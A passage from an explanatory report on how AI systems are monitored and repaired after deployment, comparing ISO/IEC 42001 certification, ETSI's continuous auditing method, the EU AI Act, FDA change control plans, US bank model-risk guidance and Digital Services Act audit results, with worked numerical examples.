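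The organisation has to analyse the cause and describe its repair by a set date. The certifier must then verify that the repair was effective. How soon this happens depends on the grade and on when the auditor found the failure:

| When the auditor finds it | Major nonconformity | Minor nonconformity |
|---|---|---|
| First certification | No certificate until the certifier has verified the repair; after six months, stage 2 starts again | The certifier reviews and accepts a plan for the repair |
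| Surveillance | LRQA makes a special visit, normally within three months | LRQA normally checks the repair at its next visit |
| Renewal | The certifier must verify the repair before the certificate expires | The certifier reviews and accepts a plan for the repair |

These rules assign the last two steps of the assurance loop, repair and a check of the repair, more clearly than most monitoring systems do. But the check can be light, because a certifier may verify a repair from documents the client supplies and need visit only "where necessary". The certifier decides whether to ask for more, such as a fresh sample of files.

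LRQA treats the special visit after a major nonconformity as the first phase of suspension and withdrawal. Under the general rules, a certifier must suspend a certificate if, for example, the management system has persistently or seriously failed to meet the requirements, or the client won't allow audits as often as required. The certificate is invalid during the suspension, which should usually last no longer than six months. If the client hasn't resolved the problem by the certifier's deadline, the certifier withdraws the certificate or narrows its scope. The people who did the audit can't make the decision to suspend or withdraw. However, the lead auditor's favourable conclusion is enough to keep a certificate in force after a surveillance visit with no major findings.

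A company that loses its certificate may lose customers, but it can still run the AI system. The lender could keep scoring applicants while its certificate is suspended, and those applicants would learn little about the reason. Anyone may ask a certifier whether a certificate is valid, but the audit findings are confidential unless the client publishes them or a law requires disclosure. This confidentiality also makes it difficult for outsiders to work out how often surveillance audits find that AI governance has lapsed.

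NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which the US agency published in 2023, covers similar topics but has no certification. It is voluntary guidance on how to govern, map, measure and manage AI risks, and it recommends that organisations monitor their systems after deployment. A company that says it follows the framework has no surveillance audits to pass and loses nothing if its practice lapses, unless a customer or regulator requires it to follow the framework.

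### How ETSI's continuous method works

A management system certificate covers an organisation, and the auditors may spend only a few hours on any one AI system. ETSI's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (TS 104 008, 2026) sets out a method for testing a single AI system against measurable requirements throughout its life. ETSI proposes this voluntary technical specification as a way to meet duties in the EU's AI Act, but acknowledges that the Act doesn't require the method.

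One of ETSI's two worked examples concerns an invented company, ACME Retail Analytics, that forecasts the coming week's sales of thousands of products for an online shop. If shoppers' behaviour changes, the shop may order too much or too little. The method deals with this risk as follows:

| Step | What happens | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | The provider collects the laws, standards and policies that apply to the system | Quality managers identify data drift as a risk to accuracy and robustness |
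| Translation | The provider turns them into requirements, metrics and thresholds | The Population Stability Index (PSI) must not exceed 0.20 |
| Trigger | A schedule or an event starts a cycle of assessment | Every day, and whenever a new model goes into service |
| Measurement | Software collects evidence and calculates the metric | It compares the training data with recent live data and gets 0.27 |
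| Report | Software compares the result with the threshold and records any failure | The index has been too high for three days in a row |
| Status | The system's conformity status changes | "Non-conformant (temporary)" |
| Follow-up | The provider makes a repair, and later cycles test it | Retrain on recent data and adjust the inputs' scaling by August 15, eight days after the report |

The hardest step is translating broad qualities, such as accuracy or privacy, into metrics. The provider names the qualities, lists the risks to each, writes a requirement for each risk, and chooses at least one metric for each requirement. The provider must also give a unit and a method of measurement for every metric, state how often each requirement will be checked, and justify any pass mark by the system's intended use. The provider records all this in a file that people can read and that also configures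 the testing software. Stakeholders (the people and organisations with an interest in the system) review and approve the file at the start and again after any significant change to the system, its data or the requirements.

A cycle can begin on a schedule or in response to an event, such as a security problem or a drop in performance, so it can reveal problems sooner than yearly visits. For example, the lender could require officers to keep at least 95 per cent of refusal files open for two minutes or more, have software check this every night, and learn of the failure within days.

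ETSI also allows for systems built from several suppliers' parts. One company's software can query the conformity status of another supplier's component, such as a hosted language model, and include the result in its own assessment. This could help customers who now have to detect unannounced model changes for themselves, but only if the supplier runs the same kind of assessment and gives them access to the results.

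### A drift alarm and its repair

The forecasting example has a measurement, a limit, a recorded failure, a plan and a date. That improves on the situation the NIST workshop participant complained about, where nobody knows what happens after an alert. The example's weakness is its metric. ETSI cites a rule of thumb that an index above 0.25 means major drift but, as with the lender's income bands, drift alone doesn't show whether the model has become less accurate.

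ETSI's method verifies a repair through the next cycle of measurement, but that check doesn't work well here. Suppose cheap products made up half of sales in the training data and now make up three-quarters. With two bins, cheap products and everything else, the index is 0.27, as in the example. The company retrains its model on recent sales alone and uses those sales as the new reference. The reference shares now match the live shares, so the index falls to zero. If the company instead uses an equal mixture of old and new data, the index falls to about 0.07. The system passes in both cases, even if the new model forecasts worse than the old one.

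If the company instead keeps the original training data as its reference, retraining can't lower PSI, because shoppers are still buying what they bought last week. Even an excellent new model would still be "non-conformant". The example doesn't settle which reference the company should use after retraining, but PSI can't confirm the repair with either one.

The company could check the system better by comparing its forecasts with actual sales, which it can do soon because it forecasts one week ahead. Sales figures understate demand for a product that sold out, but they bear on what the shop cares about. ETSI requires each metric to be relevant to its requirement, so a careful reviewer could insist on adding forecast error, but the published example goes from requirement to report without it.

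### A leak rate that passes

In the other example, an AI assistant reads customers' support tickets, summarises them and drafts replies for staff. It might copy names, email addresses or phone numbers into its summaries or logs. The requirement is that answers and logs contain no readable personal data. The metric is the proportion of outputs and log entries in which a scanner detects personal data, and the threshold is 0.5 per cent. In July 2025 the measured rate was 0.3 per cent, and the report rated the system "conformant".

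The example turns a requirement of zero leaks into a limit of one flagged item in 200. ETSI explains that zero is often impractical because detection tools raise false alarms, and that the engineering team documented anything below 0.5 per cent as an acceptable risk. This is a reasonable argument for some tolerance, but it doesn't show that the limit should be 0.5 per cent. If the system produces 100,000 outputs and log entries in a month, the scanner would flag 300 of them, and the system could have passed with 500. The example includes no step in which someone reads the flagged entries to find out whether they are false alarms or real leaks, although the difference matters greatly to the customers concerned.

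The scanner can also miss leaks. If it found only half of the entries with personal data and raised no false alarms, a measured rate of 0.3 per cent would mean a true rate of 0.6 per cent, which is over the limit. ETSI's general rules require providers to identify sources of uncertainty, including any AI inside the testing tools. This scanner uses a language-processing model to find names, but the example gives no margin of error.

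Evidence can also expire before an auditor sees it. The provider keeps the scan results for 180 days, so an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor who asked for them once a year would find about half a year's worth, although the provider might have kept its summary reports for longer.

The two examples treat their limits in the same way. When sales forecasts drift, the check visibly fails and a repair plan follows. The privacy check passes even though personal data may have leaked, because the provider's engineers decided in advance how much leakage was acceptable. A reader could easily take that pass as more reassuring than it is.

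### Who sets the limits, and what they leave out

Under TS 104 008, the provider leads the choice of metrics and assessment criteria and runs the measurement software. The role of outsiders depends on which of three paths the provider takes. In self-assessment, the provider reviews the report, records the system's status and announces it. In third-party assessment, an independent body examines the report and the evidence, reaches its own conclusion and typically issues the statement of conformity. On the certification path, an accredited certifier audits a report from either of the other paths and decides whether to issue or revoke a certificate.

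Where applicable, an outside assessor must verify or formally accept the scope and the metrics, which gives it a chance to question the 0.5 per cent. In self-assessment, no assessor has this role. Stakeholders are supposed to approve the method, but the provider identifies them and may leave out the customers whose phone numbers appear in support tickets. *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring* (2021), an early analysis of the EU's proposed AI law, called for turning vague concepts into verifiable criteria and for stronger safeguards where companies check themselves. ETSI's method addresses the criteria much more than the safeguards.

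The measuring software does not cover every risk. A requirement can enter the process only if auditors can check it continuously and it either provides metrics or allows someone to derive them. A provider may also decide to accept a risk, and ETSI excludes accepted risks from the assessment. A system can therefore conform fully to the requirements assessed even if its provider has excluded some risks by accepting them. Providers must document the risks they identify, so an outside assessor could at least look for omissions.

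Dorian Knoblauch, a researcher who helped develop the method, described its limits in an early presentation, *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment* (2023). Some assessment is still manual, the translation step involves subjective choices, and some important aspects of quality can't be measured. At the lender, software can record how long a file was open, but it can't easily tell whether the officer thought about the case, understood the model's weaknesses or felt free to overrule it. Officers who know about a two-minute limit may also leave a file open without reading it. An auditor who interviews five of them is more likely to find this out.

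BABL AI's *Continuous AI Assurance Still Starts With a Point in Time* describes a related difficulty, which it calls the bootstrapping problem. Before software can check anything continuously, somebody has to judge at a particular moment that the requirements, metrics and limits are the right ones. If that judgement is poor, or was good but is now out of date, the software will go on applying it. BABL AI has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells AI audits, but the argument is sound.

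The provider also controls the evidence. ETSI envisages a "living certificate", which a certifier's computers could automatically renew or revoke using data from the provider. The provider would be liable for the integrity of the data, and the certifier for applying the rules correctly. In a 2023 paper that preceded the specification, Knoblauch and Großmann proposed tamper-proof data collection and a separation of duties between the parties. The specification calls for encryption, limited access and integrity checks. These measures make it harder to alter a record once it has been collected, but they can't reveal that a provider has left a troublesome log out of the measurements from the start.

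### When the due date passes

The report on the forecasting system gives the company until August 15 to retrain its model. The specification doesn't state what happens if the company misses this deadline. It requires providers to document "escalation mechanisms" without prescribing any, and it requires a system's status to be "revoked or adjusted" when results miss their limits. The forecasting system's status has already been adjusted to "non-conformant (temporary)", and nothing in the rules makes that status permanent after a given time or obliges the company to stop supplying forecasts. Each assessed system must have a named owner with the authority to allocate resources and accept risks. That owner could commission the retraining, or extend the deadline, raise the limit to 0.30 and record a justification.

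Under continuous auditing, a certifier's scheme could make a missed deadline grounds for revoking the certificate. *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment*, a paper from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, describes sending reports to a governing authority, which decides whether to issue or revoke a certificate. In self-assessment, the company that missed the deadline also records the consequences. Failures take longer to detect under ISO/IEC 42001 certification, but the rules for handling them are firmer. The certifier sets a time limit for resolving a suspension and must withdraw the certificate or reduce its scope if the client doesn't meet it.

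One way to close the gap is to make approval lapse unless somebody renews it. In Srivastava's R-BED proposal, every permission to deploy a system has a date, an expiry and the name of the person who gave it, and renewal requires a new authorisation. An expiry date has little force if the people who enforce it want the system to stay on, but the company that had failed to make the repair would still have to act to keep its permission.

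### A small trial and little sign of use

*Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI Systems* (Knoblauch and Shrestha, 2025) describes the published trial of ETSI's method on a system that answers questions about medical images. The researchers trained the system on a collection of radiology images and assessed it with part of a questionnaire on AI in medical devices. The questionnaire comes from the association of Germany's notified bodies, the organisations that assess such devices before they go on sale.

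The trial was a proof of concept on one system. It illustrates how to turn professional guidelines into measurable attributes, which is useful because medical guidelines are detailed and nobody wrote them with this software in mind. It is much weaker evidence about maintenance over time. Testing that would mean following a system in use for months, recording what the software caught and missed, and comparing the result with an ordinary audit. The trial also isn't independent. According to Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Continuous auditing of AI systems in accordance with the EU AI Act*, the institute played a key role in the consortium that worked on the specification.

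Its developers are already extending the method. In *Automating Lifecycle Compliance*, Knoblauch and Großmann (2026) apply it to general-purpose AI models as well as high-risk systems, and describe its output as a "continuously valid declaration of conformity". At the launch in January 2026, ETSI (2026) said the specification would let providers and auditors detect nonconformities in real time. Both claims hold only for requirements that someone has turned into a metric.

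There are few signs of adoption. Knogin, a software vendor, advertises a product that automates the full cycle under TS 104 008 and starts an assessment after a new deployment, drift, a security incident or a fall in accuracy. This suggests that at least one company expects demand for such a product. But a product page is not evidence that a certifier has suspended a certificate because of such data, or that a provider has repaired a system sooner.

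Certifiers could combine the two approaches. The general rules require surveillance to include on-site audits and allow "other means of monitoring the certified client's performance" between visits. An ISO/IEC 42001 certifier could ask the lender for a nightly feed of reading times and send an auditor when the figures fell. The auditor could ask the officers why nobody was reading the files, and the certifier could suspend the certificate if the lender failed to fix the problem.

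## What must regulated firms do when a deployed system changes or declines?

Legal requirements are mandatory, unlike certification, which a company can give up and still operate. The EU's AI Act, US medical device rules and US bank supervision all cover systems that change after launch. They differ mainly in whether anyone outside the company examines a change before it affects the public. All three let the company set most of the thresholds for failure.

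### A better model that is worse for some people

Suppose the lender retrains its loan-scoring model on recent data, then tests the old and new versions on the same 10,000 past cases, all with known outcomes. A fifth of the applicants are over 60.

| Applicants | Cases | Old model's errors | New model's errors | Old accuracy | New accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 and under | 8,000 | 560 | 320 | 93% | 96% |
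| Over 60 | 2,000 | 240 | 320 | 88% | 84% |
| All | 10,000 | 800 | 640 | 92% | 93.6% |

The new model makes 160 fewer mistakes in total, but 80 more on older applicants. If the lender looks only at the bottom row, it will deploy the new model.

Later monitoring could easily miss the problem, because a random check of 400 cases would include only about 80 people over 60. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 88 to 84 per cent, the lender would need about 450 older applicants, which would take a random sample of more than 2,200 cases.

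The same table could describe a hospital tool that looks for fractures in X-rays, with patients in place of applicants. The lender's model illustrates the AI Act and the banking rules, and the fracture tool illustrates the medical device rules.

### The EU's duties after launch

The AI Act's heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because of its use, such as recruitment, education or credit scoring, or because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device or a lift. Most duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. A lender is a provider if it builds its own scoring model. If it buys one, it is a deployer and must monitor the system and tell the provider about problems.

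These duties don't apply yet, so nobody knows how well they work. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Most systems already in service when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly, which gives companies a reason to leave ageing models unchanged.

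Under Article 72, a provider must write a post-market monitoring plan, which forms part of the system's technical documentation. It must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, and use them to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. These include an "appropriate" level of accuracy. The provider chooses the metrics and states the accuracy level in the instructions for use.

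If a provider has reason to think that its system doesn't comply, Article 20 requires it to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system, and to tell the deployers. If the system also puts health, safety or fundamental rights at risk, the provider must investigate the causes and inform the authorities.

Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The provider must report as soon as it has established that a link between its system and the incident is reasonably likely, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for disrupted critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement.

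The lender's new model might not trigger any of this. If the instructions specify 90 per cent accuracy overall, the model passes. The Act does require providers to examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and, where appropriate, to report performance for particular groups. A careful lender would have produced the table above, but the Act sets no maximum gap between the rows. The errors would be a serious incident if they amounted to unlawful discrimination, but that is a legal judgement. Older applicants could get worse decisions for months before anyone decided that the 15 days had begun.

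### Self-assessment and substantial modifications

High-risk systems need a conformity assessment before they go into service. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) describes who carries it out. A notified body is an outside organisation that a government has designated to do these assessments.

| System | Assessor |
|---|---|
| Biometric systems whose provider has fully applied the official technical standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
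| Other biometric systems | A notified body |
| Credit scoring, employment, education, law enforcement and other listed uses | The provider |
| AI in products such as medical devices, machinery and toys | Usually a notified body, under the product's own law |
| AI in vehicles | Nobody under the AI Act at present |

For most of the listed uses, the provider assesses itself. It checks its quality management system and technical documentation, and confirms that its development process and monitoring match that documentation. The lender's monitoring plan could go into use without anyone outside the company having read it.

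AI in products gets more outside scrutiny, but the Act treats an AI component as high-risk only if the product's own law already requires an outside assessment. Jacobs and colleagues, who work for Germany's accreditation body, argue that this rule neglects risks specific to AI. A product that was simple and safe before it contained AI may stay in a low-risk class afterwards.

A system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". The Act defines this as a change that the provider did not plan in the original assessment and that affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. If a system continues to learn in use, changes that the provider determined in advance and recorded in the technical documentation don't count as substantial. A guide by AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisory agency, repeats this exception.

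A lender can introduce a retrained model without another assessment if its documentation provides for yearly retraining within stated limits. If the retraining was unplanned, the lender must decide whether it affects compliance and, if it does, carry out a new assessment. By contrast, the provider of a biometric system certified by a notified body must tell that body about any planned change that could affect compliance.

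National authorities can demand a provider's documents, investigate a system and order a correction by a deadline. A provider that breaches its duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, and for a large company the higher figure is the limit. Certifiers make routine follow-up visits, but the Act has no equivalent for self-assessed systems, so often only the provider will check whether a repair worked.

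### Medical devices: permission for future changes

In the United States, a company usually needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell a medical device that relies on AI, and again to make a change that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. A manufacturer that retrained its software every few months would have to apply repeatedly. In December 2022 Congress wrote an alternative into law, the predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer submits the plan with its application to sell the device. If the FDA authorises it, changes that follow the plan need no further application.

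FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan for an AI device contain three parts:

- **A description of the modifications.** Examples are retraining on new data and accepting images from another make of scanner. Each change must be specific enough to test and must stay within the device's intended use, as Healthcare Dive reports.
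- **A modification protocol.** This explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. It includes the acceptance criteria, the results a new version must achieve.
- **An impact assessment.** This covers the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together, since several small changes could add up to a large one.

The guidance first appeared in final form in December 2024. For a test to be credible under that version, which Innolitics' *2024 FDA Guidance* (2024) transcribes, the test data should be independent of the training data, should generally come from several sites, and should represent the intended patients in characteristics such as age, sex and race. The same standards apply whether a person installs the update or the software updates itself.

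For the fracture tool, the rules work out roughly as follows:

| Change | What the manufacturer must do |
|---|---|
| A minor fix that doesn't significantly affect safety or effectiveness | Document it |
| Planned retraining that meets the criteria | Release it under the plan |
| Planned retraining that fails a criterion | Record the failure and hold back the new version |
| Retraining by a method that isn't in the plan | Apply to the FDA if the change is significant |
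| Using the tool to look for bone cancer | Apply to the FDA |

Whether the manufacturer can release the retrained model depends on the acceptance criteria in its plan. If the plan requires only that overall accuracy not fall, the manufacturer can release the new version. If the plan also requires that accuracy not fall by more than 2 points in any age group, the new version fails because its accuracy fell by more than that in at least one group.

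The exact wording of the criterion matters too. Suppose the manufacturer tests each version on a different set of 100 patients over 60 and measures a 4-point fall in accuracy, with a margin of error of nearly 10 points. Under a criterion of "no statistically significant fall", the new version passes, because the fall could be due to chance. If the manufacturer must instead show that accuracy has fallen by no more than 2 points, the version fails, because the data can't rule out a larger fall. The manufacturer would then have to test more patients over 60 before it could release the update.

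The manufacturer proposes these criteria, but FDA reviewers see them before anyone knows how the new version will perform. Reviewers can ask for a separate limit for each age group. They have an opportunity to do so because the impact assessment should address bias, according to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025).

Another rule limits gradual decline across an industry. Many devices reach the market because their makers show they are substantially equivalent to an existing device. If the existing device has a change plan, the maker of the new device must compare it with the version that existed before any changes under the plan. A competitor therefore can't base its comparison on an update that the FDA never examined.

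### Measuring devices in use

A change plan covers updates, but it may not address a device that gets worse without being updated, for example because a hospital buys new X-ray machines. Other rules apply then, and they depend on someone noticing the decline. Manufacturers must investigate complaints and generally report deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions to the FDA within 30 days. If they correct or remove a device to reduce a health risk, they must report it within ten working days. They must also check that a corrective action works, and FDA inspectors can ask for the records.

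These rules work better for a device that breaks than for one whose error rate rises gradually. If the fracture tool misses an older patient's broken wrist, the doctor may blame a difficult image. The extra 80 errors in 10,000 cases become visible only when someone collects the results and sorts them by age. The 2022 law lets the FDA require, as part of a change plan, that a manufacturer notify the agency if the device doesn't function as intended, but someone still has to measure the device's performance.

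In September 2025, in *Measuring and Evaluating Artificial Intelligence-enabled Medical Device Performance in the Real World*, the FDA asked for public comments on which metrics people use, where the data come from, and what should trigger a response. It had already authorised more than 1,000 AI devices. HLC's *AI as health care*, a law firm's review, lists new frameworks for evaluating real-world performance among the FDA's priorities for 2026, but describes them as still to come. The priorities also include finishing guidance on change plans for medical devices in general.

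Recalls give some idea of how often AI devices fail. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, published in JAMA Health Forum in 2025, examined 950 devices and linked 60 of them to 182 recalls. About 43 per cent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Such early recalls suggest weak testing before launch more than slow drift. The figures can't show how common drift is, because a manufacturer that doesn't measure a decline has no reason to recall the device.

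Outsiders often lack the data to check a device's performance themselves. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) reviewed the FDA's public summaries for 691 devices and found that 95.5 per cent gave no demographic information about the patients in the tests. A hospital usually couldn't tell from the summary whether a fracture tool had ever worked well for people over 60. The manufacturer may have given the FDA more information than the summary contains.

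### Banks: validation without a binding rule

In April 2011, before modern AI, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance to US banks on this problem, which they called "model risk". Under the Federal Reserve's version, SR 11-7, banks were expected to check that a model's design was sound, monitor it in use, and compare its predictions with what happened. They were also expected to have each model validated by people who had not built it, and to review every model at least once a year.

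The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, known as SR 26-2, replaced SR 11-7 on April 17, 2026. The OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) issued the same text. The regulators expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The new guidance keeps the main activities but drops the yearly minimum for reviews, so their timing now depends on the model and how often it changes.

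Ongoing monitoring means checking whether a model still performs as expected when products, customers or markets change. Outcomes analysis compares predictions with results. It should look at groups of borrowers as well as the total, because errors in different groups can offset each other. Suppose the lender is a large bank, and its retrained model predicts 120 defaults among 2,000 loans. A year later there have been 118. The model predicted 80 defaults among borrowers aged 60 and under, and 92 occurred. It predicted 40 among older borrowers, and only 26 occurred. Chance alone would typically move the number of defaults among older borrowers by about 6, so the model probably overestimates their risk.

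Validation is supposed to catch such mistakes. Under SR 26-2, it should include "effective challenge", which is critical analysis by experts who are independent enough to be objective and have enough standing to get a model changed. These experts can be the bank's own employees. Validation normally comes before a model's first use, but a bank with an urgent need may start early if it adds safeguards such as closer monitoring. The same principles apply to models from outside suppliers, even if the supplier won't reveal the code.

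The bank sets its own performance thresholds. When results stay outside them, SR 26-2 advises the bank to consider adjusting, recalibrating or rebuilding the model, with no deadline. A validator who splits the defaults by age would find the problem, but the guidance doesn't call for results by group. It also defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences", where the 2011 text had "adverse consequences". Under the newer definition, a retrained model that cuts the bank's losses may look less risky than the old one, even though it treats older applicants worse.

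Other laws still protect those applicants. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits lenders from discriminating by age, among other grounds. But even if the lender's model doesn't use age, it might treat older people worse based on other data, such as sources of income. Lawyers call this disparate impact, and in July 2025 the OCC told its examiners to stop looking for it. In April 2026 the OCC also withdrew its 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models, including an appendix on compliance.

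SR 26-2 is not enforceable, and regulators say in it that they won't criticise a bank for failing to follow it. They can still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or an "unsafe or unsound" practice. In August 2026 the OCC (2026) and the FDIC adopted a rule that defines this phrase and changes when examiners issue "matters requiring attention", which are formal notices to fix a problem. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee wants regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder to issue such criticism. The senator argues that the policies could obstruct oversight of growing AI risks.

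### Generative AI at banks

SR 26-2 excludes generative AI, which produces content such as text, and agentic AI, which takes actions by itself. The regulators excluded them because both are new and changing quickly. A bank that replaced its scoring model with a language model would therefore move a lending decision outside the guidance. The bank would still have a general duty to manage risk, as the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out.

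The OCC partly filled this gap in November 2026 with *Super Intelligence*, a framework for bank examiners. The title is the agency's new term for AI, following an executive order. The framework covers uses from credit decisions to fraud detection, and the OCC says it applies more to generative and agentic systems than to traditional models. It ranks systems by the harm they could do rather than by their sophistication, so a simple program that can make payments could pose more risk than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

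The framework suggests that banks monitor rare events that could cause serious harm as well as average performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). That would help with some failures that a good average hides. But the framework sets no requirements for banks, and thresholds "may be calibrated" to the use. An examiner who read it could ask a bank about older applicants, but a bank with no answer would not have violated the framework.

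Meanwhile, the Federal Reserve and two other US regulators have also been asking banks whether they use Chinese-developed technology and can control increasingly autonomous systems, according to *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026). State attorneys general want Congress to go further, according to *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026).

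### Should the company choose the threshold?

| Regime | What the company chooses | Who examines the choice before use |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, self-assessed system | Metrics, accuracy level, monitoring schedule | Nobody outside the company |
| AI Act, notified body involved | The same | The notified body |
| US medical device with a change plan | Proposed changes, tests and acceptance criteria | The FDA |
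| US bank | Performance thresholds, frequency of checks, response | The bank's own validators; examiners may look later |

There are good reasons not to put a single number in the law. An accuracy of 92 per cent may be fine for a fracture tool when a radiologist reads every image, but dangerous when nobody does. SR 26-2 makes a similar argument about banks, which can use similar models for different purposes and face different risks. Delaying a better model can also do harm. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, an opinion article, credits the new guidance with recognising the risk of not using models. In the example, a strict ban on any decline for any group would keep the old model in service, resulting in 160 extra errors in every 10,000 cases.

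The company gains from a loose threshold, while other people bear many of the errors. The lender has little financial reason to look for older applicants it wrongly refused, since it never sees the loans they would have repaid. It could also set its limit after seeing the results, allowing a fall of 5 points because the actual fall was 4. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, another opinion article, argues that the regulators have left bankers to sort out many of their concerns about AI themselves.

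Letting a company set its limits privately and change them later is more objectionable than letting it propose them. The FDA's change plans largely avoid this problem, because the manufacturer has to commit to its criteria before it has the results, and the regulator can reject those criteria. The method needs skilled reviewers, and it fails if they don't ask about the right groups. But it allows different limits for different devices.

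It also encourages companies to think about remedies before they are under pressure to release an update. A hospital might keep the old fracture model for patients over 60 and use the new one for everyone else. A lender that chose a model by the applicant's age could break discrimination law, so it would probably have to collect better data on older applicants and retrain again.

The EU could move in the same direction without a new law. Under the text that AESIA reproduces, the European Commission can require notified bodies to assess credit scoring and the other listed uses that providers now assess themselves. It must first consider how well self-assessment prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. The duties for those uses start in December 2027, so the Commission will have little evidence before 2028 of how well self-assessment prevents harm.

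## Do annual audits required by law lead to repairs?

The EU's Digital Services Act and New York City's Local Law 144 both require yearly audits and have a record on whether repairs follow. The EU's AI Act and the US banking guidance don't have much of one, because the AI Act's main duties haven't started and the guidance isn't enforceable. The Digital Services Act covers the largest online platforms, including the algorithms that choose what their users see, and Local Law 144 covers software that helps employers choose among job applicants. A platform that fails its audit must publish a reply to the auditor's recommendations, but an employer in New York can publish a bad result and keep using the software unchanged.

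### The yearly audit under the Digital Services Act

The Act's strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. These include Facebook, YouTube, TikTok, X and the Chinese marketplace AliExpress. The European Commission added ChatGPT in August 2026, classing it as a search engine (Peers, *Digital Services Act*, 2026). OpenAI had declared 159.1 million EU users for it (Rijo, *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*, 2026). The company has until the end of December to comply, so ChatGPT's first audit is still to come.

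Each service must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor checks whether the service meets dozens of obligations. For example, the service must tell people who report illegal content what it decided, disclose the main factors in its recommender system (the algorithm that selects and ranks posts or videos), and assess the risks it creates for children, elections and public health. Most of the obligations concern the controls and commitments around a system, not the system's behaviour.

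The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2023) defines three grades of conclusion:

| Conclusion on an obligation | Meaning | What the auditor adds |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | The platform complied | Nothing |
| Positive with comments | The platform complied, but the auditor suggests improvements or has remarks on the platform's own benchmarks | Recommendations, with a timeframe where applicable |
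| Negative | The platform did not comply | Recommendations, with a timeframe where applicable |

The platform then has a month to adopt an "audit implementation report" that describes how it will carry out each recommendation, or gives its reasons for refusing and any alternative it has chosen. It must publish this report and the audit within three months of receiving the audit.

The auditor can't force a platform to repair anything. To force a repair, the Commission can investigate the platform, accept binding commitments from it or fine it up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, but it has to establish the breach for itself. The Act doesn't require anyone to check a repair before the next yearly audit.

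### Fewer failures, but almost nobody passes

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the first two rounds of audits. KPMG is one of the auditors, so it has an interest in the audit system looking useful, but it worked from published reports that anyone can check.

| | First round (2024) | Second round (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Services in the comparison | 19 | 23 |
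| Positive conclusions | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative conclusions | 11% | 6% |
| Services with a negative overall opinion | 84% | 83% |

The share of failed obligations almost halved, but the share of services that failed overall hardly changed. In the second round, 19 services received a negative overall opinion. Only the adult site Stripchat received a fully positive one. Snapchat received a positive opinion with comments, and Facebook and Instagram received no overall opinion.

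Under the Commission's regulation, one negative conclusion makes the whole audit opinion negative. In the second round, Google's five audited services had about 70 obligations each and passed 94 per cent of them. If a service has 70 independent obligations and a 94 per cent chance of passing each, its chance of passing them all is 0.94⁷⁰, or about 1 per cent. To have an even chance of passing them all, it would need a 99 per cent chance of passing each.

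Failures to meet real obligations aren't independent. At Google, one late response to one notice led to a negative conclusion for each of Maps, Play and Shopping. When failures cluster, more services have none, so the true chance of a clean result is probably higher than 1 per cent. The overall opinion is still a poor measure of change, because a service that cuts its failures from ten to one gets the same grade.

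The fall from 11 to 6 per cent is more informative, but the two groups are not the same because four of the services in the second round were new. The three grades also add up to 100 per cent in both years, so the percentages leave out obligations on which the auditor reached no conclusion. A failure can therefore disappear from the figures if the auditor stops giving an opinion on it. Wikipedia went from being the only service with no negative conclusions to having the highest share of them, but this may partly reflect how conclusions were counted. Its auditor graded whole articles of the Act, and KPMG applied each grade to every obligation within the article, so a single problem could count several times.

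The average also conceals some large movements in both directions:

| Obligation | Negative in 2024 | Negative in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people who report content what the platform decided and how to challenge it | 15% | 43% |
| Give priority to notices from "trusted flaggers", organisations with recognised expertise in finding illegal content | 0% | 23% |
| Process reports of illegal content in a timely and careful way | 36% | 14% |
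| Explain recommender systems and offer one that doesn't rely on profiling | 13–25% | 0% |

KPMG observes that platforms have made short-term corrections to how they handle illegal content, but that evidence of long-term effectiveness is limited. This is to be expected after only two rounds of audits, because a repair made after the first had been through at most one more.

### What 95 per cent and 5 per cent mean

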